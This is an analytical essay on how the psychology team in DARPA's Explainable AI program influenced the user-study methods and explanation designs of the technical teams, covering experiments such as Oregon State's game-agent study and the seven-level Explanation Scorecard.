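The same researchers' second model, described in *CoAX* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), simulates a user who recalls earlier cases, relies most on those that are similar and recent, and forgets the rest. Some of the 20 students the researchers had observed looked only at which attributes the explanation marked as important and ignored their values. Others became confused and stopped using the explanation. A developer who knows that users do this can change the display or the instructions. The researchers also used their simulated users to explore questions that would be costly to study with real participants.

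For data that fit in a table with five or six columns, these programs can predict which label a layperson will expect an AI system to give and how different explanations change that expectation. They do not predict whether the layperson will trust the system appropriately, or how an experienced analyst will interpret a video.

The psychology team could have treated its 73 cases of explaining similarly, by identifying what the explainers did and writing a program to do the same. This would have been a much larger job, because people have only a few ways to reason about six numbers, while a colleague explaining a complex machine can ask a question, tell a story, draw a diagram or change the subject.

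## Influence on how the technical teams tested their systems

The technical teams had no software that could predict how well an explanation would work, so they had to test their explanations on people. The psychology team's strongest claim to have influenced them is that it helped them run these tests properly. Gunning and colleagues called the psychology team's descriptive models critical to the program's user studies. According to Gunning and Aha, the team also helped the Naval Research Laboratory, the program's evaluator, prepare its first evaluation framework. The framework was a template for the technical teams' first formal experiments, in the fall of 2018.

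These authors knew the program as well as anyone. Gunning created it and managed it until 2019, and Aha and Vorm each led the evaluation team. They also had an interest in its success, and they named no study that a technical team had designed differently because of the descriptive models. Judging the claim requires knowing what the teams would probably have measured without the psychologists.

### The evaluator's four conditions

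Under the framework, each technical team chose a test problem, trained its system, measured the system's accuracy, and then had people perform a task with it. The experiments were to include four conditions:

| Condition | What participants use | For the truck classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanation | The team's system with its explanations switched off | The label alone |
| With explanation | The same system, which explains every output | The label, a heat map and a sentence |
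| Partial explanation | The same system with part of each explanation removed | The label and the heat map |
| Control | A state-of-the-art system that cannot explain itself | A label from a conventional classifier |

Suppose analysts make the right decision on 80% of videos without explanations, 83% with the heat map, and 88% with the full explanation. The full explanation raises their accuracy by eight percentage points, and most of the gain comes from the sentence. But if they reach 91% with the conventional classifier because it makes fewer mistakes, their agency should buy that system, even though the explanations help. DARPA needed the comparison with a conventional classifier because it expected the most accurate learning methods to be the hardest to explain.

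The framework had no condition with an empty explanation, so it could not rule out that people did better merely because they had something to read. Removing part of an explanation tests this to some extent.

The framework used the five categories of the psychology team's process model to measure the effect on users: goodness, satisfaction, mental model, task performance, and appropriate trust and reliance.

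### What DARPA had already proposed

Most of those categories predated the psychology team. DARPA showed bidders a list of measures on 11 August 2016, nearly nine months before the team was due to start. The table compares that list with the measures in the team's 2018 report, *Metrics for Explainable AI*.

| DARPA's list, 2016 | Psychology team's measures, 2018 | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Users rate how clear and useful the explanation is | A satisfaction scale for users and a goodness checklist for independent judges | Standard wording, and a separate judgment of the explanation itself |
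| Users understand single decisions, the overall model, and its strengths and weaknesses; they predict what it will do and how to intervene | Eleven methods for finding out what users think, with the strengths and weaknesses of each | Procedures for measuring what DARPA had named |
| Explanations improve users' decisions; artificial tasks diagnose their understanding | Success, speed, predictions, and the number of trials users need to reach a set standard | A measure of how quickly people learn |
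| Users trust the system appropriately and use it appropriately in future | Trust ratings repeated during use | A record of how trust changes |
| Users identify and correct errors ("extra credit") | A short passage on how easily users can correct the system | Less emphasis |
| No equivalent | A checklist of reasons for wanting an explanation | A new measure, of curiosity |

DARPA had already decided that satisfaction was not enough and that researchers should test understanding, performance and trust. It had also considered asking users to predict what a system would do. The control condition also dates from the 2016 announcement, in which DARPA planned to test existing machine-learning techniques with a basic interface as a baseline. The partial condition may owe more to the psychologists, who suggested comparing a system with a version whose explanations were "somehow hobbled".

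The psychology team's main addition was practical advice on measuring whether people can predict what a system will do. To measure this, a developer has to choose the cases, word the question and score the answers. The team advised developers to have a clear reason for their choice of cases, and to ask participants how confident they were and why they expected that result. It also recommended using more than one method, because people who do well on one test of understanding may do badly on another. In one study the team cited, people who drew adequate diagrams of a system were no better at predicting its behavior.

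The process model also linked the separate headings on DARPA's list through hypotheses that teams could test. A team using the list alone could report that explanations had improved both understanding and performance, but the model gave it a reason to check whether the participants who understood the system best also performed best.

By 2019, Gunning and Aha's table of measurement categories no longer included correcting errors, although the same article also printed DARPA's original list, which did. The omission probably made little difference to the first experiments, since DARPA had thought that most techniques of the time could not support correction.

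The advice came early enough to influence the teams' tests. DARPA included the process model in its program update of November 2017, about a year before the first formal evaluations. The same slides contained DARPA's own list, unchanged from 2016. But the technical teams had begun planning before then, because DARPA had told bidders in its announcement to propose their own way of measuring explanations for the first phase.

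### 12,700 participants and a scoring system

About 12,700 people took part in the program's user studies, according to Gunning and colleagues. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them through the experiments, in person or by video call. The other 10,800, or 85%, did the experiments on their own, for instance on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

This is a lot of testing for a field that had often relied on developers' intuitions. But it isn't clear evidence of the psychologists' influence, because DARPA had planned similar testing in 2016. Its announcement described automated tests that developers could run at any time, tests on Mechanical Turk perhaps once a month, and more intensive tests with people once a year.

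After the program gave up its plan for common test problems, the evaluator could not rank the teams by their participants' scores. Instead, for the final year, an evaluation team under Eric Vorm at the Naval Research Laboratory developed an explanation scoring system that rated the design of each user study. It covered the task, the field of application, the explanations and their interface, the users, the hypothesis, and the collection and analysis of data.

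Under such a system, a test of the truck classifier might lose points for using participants who had never seen a military checkpoint, or for having no hypothesis about which mistakes the explanation would help them catch. A high score would mean that the study could show whether the explanation worked, so a well-designed study of a useless heat map should also score highly.

The scoring system shows that the program came to take experimental method seriously, as the psychology team had urged from the start. But Gunning and colleagues credit the system to the evaluation team, and Vorm, a specialist in how people work with intelligent machines, could have seen the importance of experimental method without the psychologists' reports.

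### Oregon State's game-playing agent

The influence of the psychology team's report is easier to trace in experiments at Oregon State University. Dodge and Burnett write that they chose two methods, retrospection and prediction, from the report's table of methods for studying mental models because these looked the most suitable for quantitative research. Their group used both in the experiment that later led them to complain about noisy measures. The experiment involved an agent that had learned to play a simple strategy game. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) describes it in detail.

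The researchers wrote the game themselves so that every participant would face the same decisions. At each decision, the agent had to attack one of four quadrants of a map. It gained points for damaging or destroying enemies and lost them for harm to itself or its allies. In training, it had learned to estimate the future points each possible attack would bring.

The 124 participants were at Oregon State, and none was a computer science major or had taken a course in AI. The researchers randomly assigned each session to one of four treatments. The first group saw only the agent's actions and the score. The second also saw saliency maps, the third also saw reward bars, and the fourth saw both the maps and the bars.

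A reward bar shows how much of an attack's expected score comes from one kind of event. The agent estimated six kinds separately and added them up:

Q(*s*, *a*) = Σ Q_c(*s*, *a*)

Here *s* is the state of the game, *a* is a possible attack, and *c* is a kind of reward, such as points for destroying an enemy fort. Suppose the agent expects one attack to gain 100 points from destroying a fort but lose 30 from later damage to allies, for a total of 70. It expects another attack to gain 60 and lose 5, for a total of 55. It chooses the first attack, and the bars show that it does so despite the greater risk to its allies.

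The researchers made the saliency maps by changing one property of an object, for example by turning a friend into an enemy, and measuring how much the agent's estimates changed. Brighter areas marked larger changes.

At each of 14 decision points, participants predicted which object the agent would attack and said why. They then saw what it did, along with any explanation their group received. At the end, in the retrospection task, they described in writing how the agent made its decisions. The researchers scored these descriptions mainly by whether they included four basic ideas, such as that the agent was trying to maximize its score.

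Participants who saw both reward bars and saliency maps scored higher on the descriptions than those who saw neither (*p* = 0.005), by roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation. Participants who saw reward bars, with or without saliency maps, scored significantly higher than those who did not (*p* = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.086).

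Eight participants also noticed a flaw in the agent. It predicted large penalties for attacking its own side, even though it now did so only when it had no other choice. It had learned this prediction during training, when it sometimes attacked at random. The eight who noticed had all seen the reward bars. If the bars had made no difference, that would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

The evidence that maps had a strength of their own is weaker. Of the 15 people who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, 10 had seen maps. But about half of all participants saw maps, so even if maps made no difference, 10 or more of the 15 would have seen them about 15% of the time.

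The predictions told a different story. No treatment was best overall, and accuracy did not improve as participants saw more decisions. Results depended mostly on the situation:

- At four decision points, at least 75% of participants without explanations were right, so there was little left to explain.
- At two others, where the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, every group did no better than random guessing.
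- At three more, the people who saw both kinds of explanation did worst and those who saw neither did best. At one of these the simple rule "attack the weakest enemy" gave the right answer, while some participants with all the information tried to take account of everything.

People given both kinds of explanation also needed more time than the separate effects of bars and maps would predict. They ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

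The psychology team's advice to use several methods was useful here. The researchers could have concluded that the explanations were useless if they had used only the prediction task. If they had relied on the written descriptions alone, they could have recommended showing users everything and missed the confusion this caused at particular moments.

The disagreement may arise partly because participants made each prediction before they saw the explanation for that decision, so an explanation could help only with later predictions. The test measured whether people could apply what they had learned to a new situation, which is harder than understanding a decision the agent has just made. The truck analyst needs both to understand the label in front of her and to anticipate the classifier's next mistake.

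The study also includes every condition in the evaluator's framework except the control system. One group received no explanations, two received partial explanations and one received the full set.

Even here, the technical team did not get the idea of measuring mental models from the psychologists. Burnett had co-written a 2015 study of explanations for a text classifier, which, according to Anderson and colleagues, found that fuller and more accurate explanations gave people better mental models. DARPA had cited the same study in its 2016 announcement as an example of how to develop and evaluate an explanation interface. The psychology team's table helped experienced researchers choose between methods, which is a smaller influence than teaching developers to test what users understand.

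### Psychologists on the technical teams

Several other technical teams had their own ideas about how to test explanations. According to DARPA's November 2017 update, the team at the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) planned a "Value of Explanation" framework for measuring effectiveness, and the Texas A&M team planned metrics for explanation effectiveness. Rutgers derived its experiments from its own theory of teaching.

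The technical teams also included experts on human thinking. PARC's team had John Anderson, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon who developed a well-known computational theory of cognition. Berkeley's team included Tom Griffiths, who studies how people learn and reason. The team at Charles River Analytics included Emilie Roth, a specialist in the psychology of complex work.

Gunning and colleagues concluded that the most effective teams combined computer science with fields such as experimental psychology and human–computer interaction. This is good evidence that psychology improved the testing, but it also makes it harder to credit the separate psychology team in Florida. When a team with its own psychologist ran a careful experiment, that psychologist was at least as likely to be the reason as a report from the Florida team.

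### Advice on method at the end of the program

The psychology team was dissatisfied with how researchers were testing AI systems. Clancey's list of the team's publications includes a 2021 technical report with recommendations on testing. Hoffman, Jalaeian and colleagues (2022) published a short version, *Top Ten Recommendations for the Development and Assessment of AI Systems*. It draws on decades of work with many kinds of system and does not single out the DARPA program, but some of its complaints plainly apply to research programs like DARPA's. One is that teams in a single program drew their graphs in different styles, which made results hard to compare.

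Their most important complaint was that tests of AI systems too often used only Mechanical Turk workers. They considered it "absolutely necessary" to include experienced operators, and they wanted tasks that kept the complications of real work. In the XAI program, 85% of participants worked without supervision, and many of the tasks had little resemblance to any job. Even Rutgers, which recruited eight medical trainees, tested far more people on ordinary photographs. A study in which students predict an agent's moves in an invented game can show that too much information confuses people, but not how much a drone operator can handle.

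Hoffman (2022), in the slides *Recommendations for the Development and Assessment of AI Systems*, reported a web search for work on explanation published between 2018 and 2021. Only 28 reports included machine-generated explanations. Only six compared types of explanation by how well people and the AI system performed together, such as in making correct decisions. The search covered the wider field, so it does not show how many of DARPA's teams made such comparisons, but it suggests that the program's emphasis on user studies had not yet become normal practice elsewhere.

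Hoffman also listed common faults in published studies, including missing instructions, poor controls and too many questionnaires. He thought the studies were often "over-designed", with long sessions and too many participants, conditions and hypotheses in one experiment. Klein, Hoffman and colleagues (2023) similarly argued in *“Minimum Necessary Rigor” in empirically evaluating human–AI work systems* that developers cannot run a long series of large, complex experiments on each prototype.

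One argument for smaller studies is that they take less time. Hoffman and colleagues describe a meeting at which a senior official said the military had lost enthusiasm for experiments because they cost too much, took too long, and gave results that were already obsolete when they arrived. The researchers cite a redesigned workstation for airborne radar operators as a better model. Eighteen operators who had spent hundreds of hours on the old workstation tried the new one for about five hours and did noticeably better than in existing records of their performance.

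Hoffman and colleagues go further and say that if ten participants show no clear gain, something is very wrong with the design. That is too strong for explanations, because with ten people in each of two groups, an effect as large as the one on written descriptions at Oregon State would reach statistical significance only about a third of the time. A developer who followed the rule would often discard an explanation that worked. But Hoffman and colleagues want improvements large enough to matter in practice, and they quote one prospective user who would abandon any system he could not understand within ten tries. By his standard the game-playing agent failed, since people predicted it no better after 14 decisions than at the start.

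But small, simple studies would have missed the most useful finding at Oregon State. Researchers there needed four groups to learn that bars and maps helped most in combination, and two measures to learn that the combination could also overwhelm people. It is better to match the size of a study to its question. A handful of analysts is enough to discover that nobody understands the phrase "motion feature", but choosing between two reasonable explanations may take a hundred people or more.

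The advice also conflicts somewhat with what the psychology team had told developers earlier. In 2018 it had recommended six kinds of measurement, one of them repeated throughout the session. A developer who followed all of these recommendations would have burdened participants in the way Hoffman later criticized. He also criticized researchers for relying on "marginal significance", a phrase the team had used in 2018 for the test of its own satisfaction scale. The team may have learned from experience, as it had said it expected to, but the technical teams had designed most of their studies when they had only the earlier advice.

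Hoffman and colleagues' first of ten recommendations was that, before an agency announces a program, specialists should study users' work and tell bidders what a system must provide. DARPA had asked for the designs before the psychology.

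## Influence on what the systems explained

A technical team could follow the psychologists' advice about experiments without changing its explanations, for example by still showing every participant the same heat map. Knowing how much psychology AI researchers were using when the program began helps in judging whether psychology also changed the explanations.

In *Explainable AI*, Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) made a rough count of articles that drew on experimental research into how people explain things. They started with the 23 articles that a workshop on explainable AI had listed as related work by 16 May 2017, the same month DARPA's program started. They excluded Lombrozo's survey of the psychology of explanation and five articles they judged off topic, which left 17. An article scored 1 if it cited the experimental research, and 2 if its method of generating explanations also came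 from that research.

Eleven articles scored 0, four scored 1 and one scored 2. The remaining article cited a work that the researchers could not find. Only four of the 14 articles with something to evaluate used data on human behavior in the evaluation. Miller and colleagues feared that AI researchers were building explanations for themselves, much as programmers tend to design software for other programmers.

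The survey was small and, by its own description, lightweight. It scored articles on their citations of psychology rather than their interest in users, so LIME, a popular tool that estimates which features most affected a single output, scored 0 although its creators had run several experiments with people. Still, if DARPA's eleven designs had matched the survey's rate of one article in 17, fewer than one would have been built on psychology. Several were built on it from the outset, so the psychological ideas in the finished systems did not necessarily come from the psychology team.

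DARPA had chosen the designs before the psychologists began work, so the psychologists could influence the explanations only when developers revised them. The psychologists made a tool that developers could use for these revisions.

### The Explanation Scorecard

The Explanation Scorecard came out of the psychology team's discussions with developers early in the program. It ranks explanations by how much they help users work out for themselves how an AI system behaves. Klein, Hoffman and Mueller (2021), in *Scorecard for Self-Explaining Capabilities of AI Systems*, suggested that it could also help people compare different approaches. *Evaluating machine-generated explanations* presents a revised version with seven levels:

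| Level | What the user gets | For the truck classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Surface features | What the AI "looked at" | A heat map that highlights the gap between the trucks |
| 2. Successes | Cases it got right | Three loading videos with correct labels |
| 3. Failures | Cases it got wrong | The checkpoint video next to a real loading video |
| 4. AI reasoning | How it decides | "Movement between vehicles that are close together means loading" |
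| 5. Diagnosis of failures | Why it got those cases wrong | "It mistakes guards for loading crews because no training video showed a checkpoint" |
| 6. Exploration | How changes to the input would affect the output | The analyst edits out the guard, and the label changes to "parked" |
| 7. Interactive adaptation | An exchange that improves both the system and the user's mental model | The analyst reports that the heat map misled her about cargo, and the system changes how it explains later labels |

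Heat maps and correct examples may make the analyst trust the classifier too much. Level 3 ranks higher because it shows failures, such as the checkpoint video, that let her reject a wrong theory of how the classifier works.

At Level 4 the user no longer has to guess the rule, but she still has to work out where it will fail. At Level 5 she is told where it will fail, and at Level 6 she can try her own cases. At Level 7 the classifier has to learn from her corrections, and the explanations have to improve as well.

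A system gets the highest level that any part of its explanation reaches, even if it skips the levels below. This makes Level 6 easier to reach than its name suggests. One loan program scored 6 for sentences telling applicants that they would have got the loan with an income of $45,000 instead of $30,000, even though applicants could only read the counterfactual and had nothing to explore.

By the same rule, draft A from the earlier example would reach Level 6 because it states that the label would have been "parked" without the "motion feature", even though the analysts in that example could not understand it. A plain sentence about the missing checkpoint videos would reach only Level 5 but could help them much more. The scale ranks explanations by the kind of information they contain, so a false or unreadable explanation can score as well as a good one. The psychologists left open whether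 explanations at higher levels give users better mental models.

### Scoring DARPA's systems and others

When the psychologists applied the Scorecard to the program's systems early on, five of the eleven offered explanations only at Level 1. According to *Evaluating machine-generated explanations*, the developers generally found the Scorecard interesting, and it let them reflect on how to improve their explanations. Discussions with the developers also led the psychologists to refine the levels.

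This is the advisers' own account of how people received their advice, and it does not identify any system that moved up a level as a result. It mentions two DARPA projects that ended with systems whose explanations users could manipulate, and it cites work by Mark Stefik, who led PARC's team. But DARPA's November 2017 slides already listed interactive displays in PARC's design, along with a module for test pilots to refine and train the system.

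The psychologists later scored 34 published systems. They found 165 reports on XAI and kept 33 that described a system and showed explanations it had generated. One report covered two systems.

Two raters working separately agreed on only about half of the systems, and on 70% after discussing their differences. A third rater then joined, and the group dropped its assumption that each level includes everything below it. Pairs of raters then agreed on between 70% and 87% of the systems, and the group resolved the remaining disagreements through discussion.

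The raters also refined the definitions of Levels 4 to 7 while scoring these systems, so their final agreement does not show that new raters would agree. Two entries with almost identical descriptions suggest that new raters might disagree. Both describe a program that finds images of things such as cats and carrots, shows heat maps, and lets users mark which images belong, but one program scored 6 and the other 7.

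The individual entries add up as follows:

| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | 9 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 12 | 2 |

Fourteen systems therefore reached Level 6 or 7, although the article's conclusion gives 11. The psychologists took the results as a sign of progress because 26% of these systems were at Level 1, compared with 45% of DARPA's early ones. With so few systems, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large in the same direction about a fifth of the time.

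The sample is also a poor guide to change over time. The researchers describe a search limited to 2019 through 2021, but 12 of the systems date from 2016 to 2018. Four of those 12 reached Level 6 or 7, compared with 10 of the 22 later ones, which is at most a slight rise. The later group includes two systems whose printed dates appear to be misprints.

None of the 34 had Level 5 as its highest level. This level may be the most useful to the truck analyst, because it would tell her which labels to doubt without her having to run tests. Only 11 of the original 165 reports described an experiment in which people used the system, so most of these explanations had not been shown to help anyone.

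### Where the teams' ideas came from

The technical teams used a good deal of psychology in their designs. The table covers six of the teams, and a seventh, Rutgers, built its system around its own theory of Bayesian teaching.

| Team | Psychological idea | Where it came from | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley | Choose explanations with a model of the user's beliefs | The team's own plan, by November 2017 | Still a proposal in the 2019 overview |
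| Charles River Analytics | Explain by causes and counterfactuals, told as a narrative | The team's own work on causal models | More trust but no better predictions in one study; better mental models and performance in a later one |
| UCLA | Theory of mind: user and machine each keep track of what the other believes | Probably the team's own research; in the program's descriptions by 2019 | One UCLA program scored Level 6 |
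| PARC | Build common ground with the user | In the project's name by November 2017 | Interactive tools for reviewing and predicting a drone's missions |
| Oregon State | Help users find information; later, guide them through a review of each decision | Information foraging theory; the US Army's after-action review; Chi's research on self-explanation | Users given the review questions found more of the agent's flaws |
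| Raytheon BBN | Rule out the alternatives that the system rejected | Theories of argument and teaching | Demonstrations on questions about images |

The Berkeley team distinguished two kinds of explanation. A *reflexive* explanation, such as a heat map, comes straight from the AI system and is the same for everyone. A *rational* explanation is selected based on what the user believes. For the truck video, a rational explanation might show an analyst who thinks the system recognizes the uniform that the label stays the same when the guard wears overalls. It would show a colleague who thinks the system recognizes cargo that the guard's hands are empty.

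Berkeley's idea of rational explanations is close to the psychology team's view that an explanation depends on the user's knowledge. But it was already in Berkeley's entry in the November 2017 slides, when the psychology team's interim draft was only just due. In 2019, Gunning and Aha still described rational explanations as something Berkeley proposed to provide.

UCLA's case is different, because the 2017 slide on its design does not mention theory of mind and the 2019 overview does. The psychologists may have influenced this change, since the idea appeared in the program's descriptions after their summary was due, and Mueller and colleagues had written that explainer and learner each need some idea of how the other thinks. However, the one-page slide may have just left the idea out, and UCLA's researchers justified it by the needs of teams of people and robots.

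They illustrated it with a game in which robot scouts look for a safe path across unknown ground that contains bombs. The robots can sense the terrain, but only the human commander knows how much each goal matters. The value of a plan is

V = θ_T φ_T + θ_R φ_R + θ_B φ_B + θ_D φ_D,

where the φ terms measure time, resources collected, bombs defused and area searched, and the θ terms are the commander's weights. The robots propose plans, explain them, and infer the weights from what she accepts. If she keeps rejecting fast routes that leave bombs behind, they increase their estimate of θ_B. Their later explanations can then address the goals she cares about.

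Shared vocabulary can make the psychologists' influence look more likely than it was. PARC and Klein's work on teamwork both used the phrase "common ground", but PARC had put it in its project's title before the psychologists produced their summary. Oregon State based its first interface on information foraging theory, which compares people searching for information to animals searching for food. Peter Pirolli, who helped develop that theory, is listed as a member of the psychology team in DARPA's 2017 slides, but the same slides already include information foraging in Oregon State's plan.

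### An agent with nothing to explain

Charles River's team applied the causal account of explanation to its first AI system and found that it did not fit. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that learned to play Amidar, an Atari game in which the player covers a board while avoiding enemies. The agent dodged so skillfully that it seemed to be planning. The researchers wanted to produce explanations such as "It went west to avoid the enemy, and would have gone straight on if the enemy had not been there."

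Druce and colleagues could not get sensible counterfactuals from the game-playing agent. When they removed enemies, marked parts of the board as already visited or moved the player, the agent's score collapsed. It had memorized good moves for familiar situations but had no general rule for choosing between moves. They compare it to an actor who storms out of a room because the script requires it and can't say what the character would do in a different scene.

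Contrastive explanation assumes that a system responds consistently when something changes. If the truck classifier had memorized its training videos, removing the guard might change the label to "parked" in one video and "passing traffic" in the next. Both counterfactuals would be true, but the analyst could learn nothing general from them. Advice about how people explain things would not have solved this problem, but training on more varied situations helped. In another game, one learning method handled 90% of new variants after training on 10,000.

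The researchers also had to describe causes in terms that users would recognize. A classifier takes pixels as input, but people want explanations that mention things like a guard or a pedestrian's clothes. The team therefore built a separate causal model that linked such concepts to the AI system's outputs.

Early results were mixed. Tittle, Niehaus and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of an AI System Explanation Interface*, had 22 people use causal narratives about a program that detects pedestrians. The narratives increased participants' trust and acceptance but did not help them predict what the program would do, which is a concern because people may trust the program when they shouldn't.

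The final study used a small battle in the strategy game StarCraft II. Participants commanded two groups of marines and could hand one to an AI agent, which helped in some situations and did harm in others. Explanations improved participants' mental models and their joint performance with the agent. The researchers found no significant improvement without explanations, but a direct comparison of the gains with and without explanations would be stronger evidence that the explanations helped.

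### How Oregon State changed its explanations

*From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) gives the reasons Oregon State's team revised its explanations more than once. After its saliency maps and reward bars produced no clear winner, the team suspected that people could not form a coherent picture of the agent because the agent had no coherent model of its world. The team built a new agent that predicts the results of each possible action. The explanation shows these predictions as a branching tree, so users can see which futures the agent considered. This would probably count as Level 4 on the Scorecard, one level above the earlier system's score.

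Twenty-two students each tried to assess an agent. Half worked with the tree, and the other half worked with an agent that did not look ahead. The first group made 48 statements about the agent's reasoning that drew on the explanations, and the second made 20.

The researchers then noticed that participants spent much of their effort deciding how to study the agent. They adapted the after-action review, which the US Army devised in the 1970s for learning from exercises. At chosen points, users write down what they think should happen next, watch what does happen, and explain why.

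In an experiment comparing both versions, participants who got the review questions reported an average of 13.2 problems with the agent's reasoning, against 6.3 for those who did not. Those with the questions also found more of the agent's ten known flaws, and a larger share of their reports were correct. Both groups saw the same explanations, so the improvement came from what users did with them, as expected from the psychologists' account of self-explanation. The study did not test the effect of predicting first separately, so it doesn't show which part of the review mattered most.

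Dodge and colleagues concluded that using an AI system's explanations is a form of learning, and they doubted approaches that treat explanations as objects to produce and consume. The psychology team had criticized the "spoon feeding" model on much the same grounds, but their article cites none of that team's work. It takes self-explanation from Chi's original study and the after-action review from the Army. DARPA had also suggested such a review in its example of the drone operator.

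### Ignored, late or too general?

Despite the missing citations, the technical teams did not all ignore the psychologists. At Oregon State, Dodge and Burnett chose two methods of measurement from the psychologists' report. Researchers from the different teams also met at program meetings, and ideas picked up in conversation often go uncited. Charles River presented its pedestrian study at a conference on naturalistic decision making, Klein's field, but this is weak evidence of contact with the psychology team because Charles River had its own specialist in that kind of work, Emilie Roth.

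The timetable better explains the original designs. By November 2017, Berkeley, PARC, Charles River and Oregon State had all chosen the psychological ideas they would start with. But timing does not explain the later changes. Oregon State replaced its agent and its explanations after the psychologists had published their first review, and Charles River changed both its game and its scenario. Each team had an opportunity to adopt the psychology team's ideas, and each account attributes the changes mainly to problems in the team's own experiments.

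Those experiments suggest that the psychology team could have indirectly affected what a system explained. The most plausible case is Oregon State, which redesigned its agent after tests using the psychologists' methods gave disappointing results. But Burnett had studied users' mental models before the program and would probably have discovered the problem with other measures.

The psychology was also sometimes too general to build from, as Charles River found when it had to choose among counterfactuals. Druce and colleagues use a philosophers' example in which some flowers die because nobody watered them. The flowers would have survived if the gardener had watered them, or if the Queen of England had. People blame the gardener, and research that Miller and colleagues had pointed to helps explain why. It found that people tend to imagine changes to events that are abnormal or that someone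 could have controlled.

The heuristic is useful to a programmer only if the program can identify what is normal. For the checkpoint video, the label would have changed if the guard had stood still or walked around the trucks, or if the drivers had parked farther apart. Guards normally walk between trucks at a checkpoint, so the heuristic might favor the parking distance. At a loading site, a man walking there with empty hands might be the abnormal event. But a program that could already identify the type of site would not have mislabeled the video. Druce and colleagues called the automatic ranking of counterfactuals a research frontier.

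Clancey describes his group's task as formulating psychological models of explanation and presenting them to AI researchers. Someone else then had to turn a model into a program, which was easier for people who already knew both fields. Berkeley had Tom Griffiths, Rutgers had Patrick Shafto, and PARC had John Anderson and his colleague Christian Lebiere, whose theory of cognition became a layer of PARC's system. The presence of such researchers best explains how psychology entered the designs, because it fits both the dates and the particular ideas each team chose.

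One could test this explanation by checking whether the five systems at Level 1 came from teams without such members, but the published account does not name those systems. The test would also be weak, because DARPA may have chosen psychologically minded teams for other qualities that led to better explanations.

### Explanations in 2025 and 2026

Recent research suggests that feature-level explanations are still in use. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) criticizes widely used tools, including LIME, for not clearly distinguishing correlation from causation. An explanation may even highlight a variable that has no statistical relationship with the outcome. For example, a truck classifier might measure camera shake so that it can subtract it from the movement it detects. A tool could correctly report that camera shake affected the label, and an analyst could wrongly conclude that shaky videos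 are more likely to show loading.

Other researchers are trying to make feature-level explanations easier to understand. Rossberg and colleagues' scale measures how well a particular group of users understands each feature in a table of data, so that developers can adapt explanations to that group. The scale is useful for higher-level explanations too, because explanations at every level in the psychologists' sample ultimately referred to features.

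Developers also still lack an agreed way to specify what a system should explain. Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025), in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, found existing transparency standards too high-level for this purpose and developed their own scoresheet. The Explanation Scorecard had not become a standard they could use instead.

Explanations at higher levels are also in use. The 2026 experiments with wines and mushrooms compared attribute weights (Level 1) with decision trees (Level 4). The 2025 study of satisfaction across 30 scenarios used counterfactuals, which the Scorecard places at Level 6. But these researchers chose explanations to suit their questions, so their studies cannot show how common each level has become. Measuring that would require independent raters to score a sample of recent systems using definitions fixed in advance.
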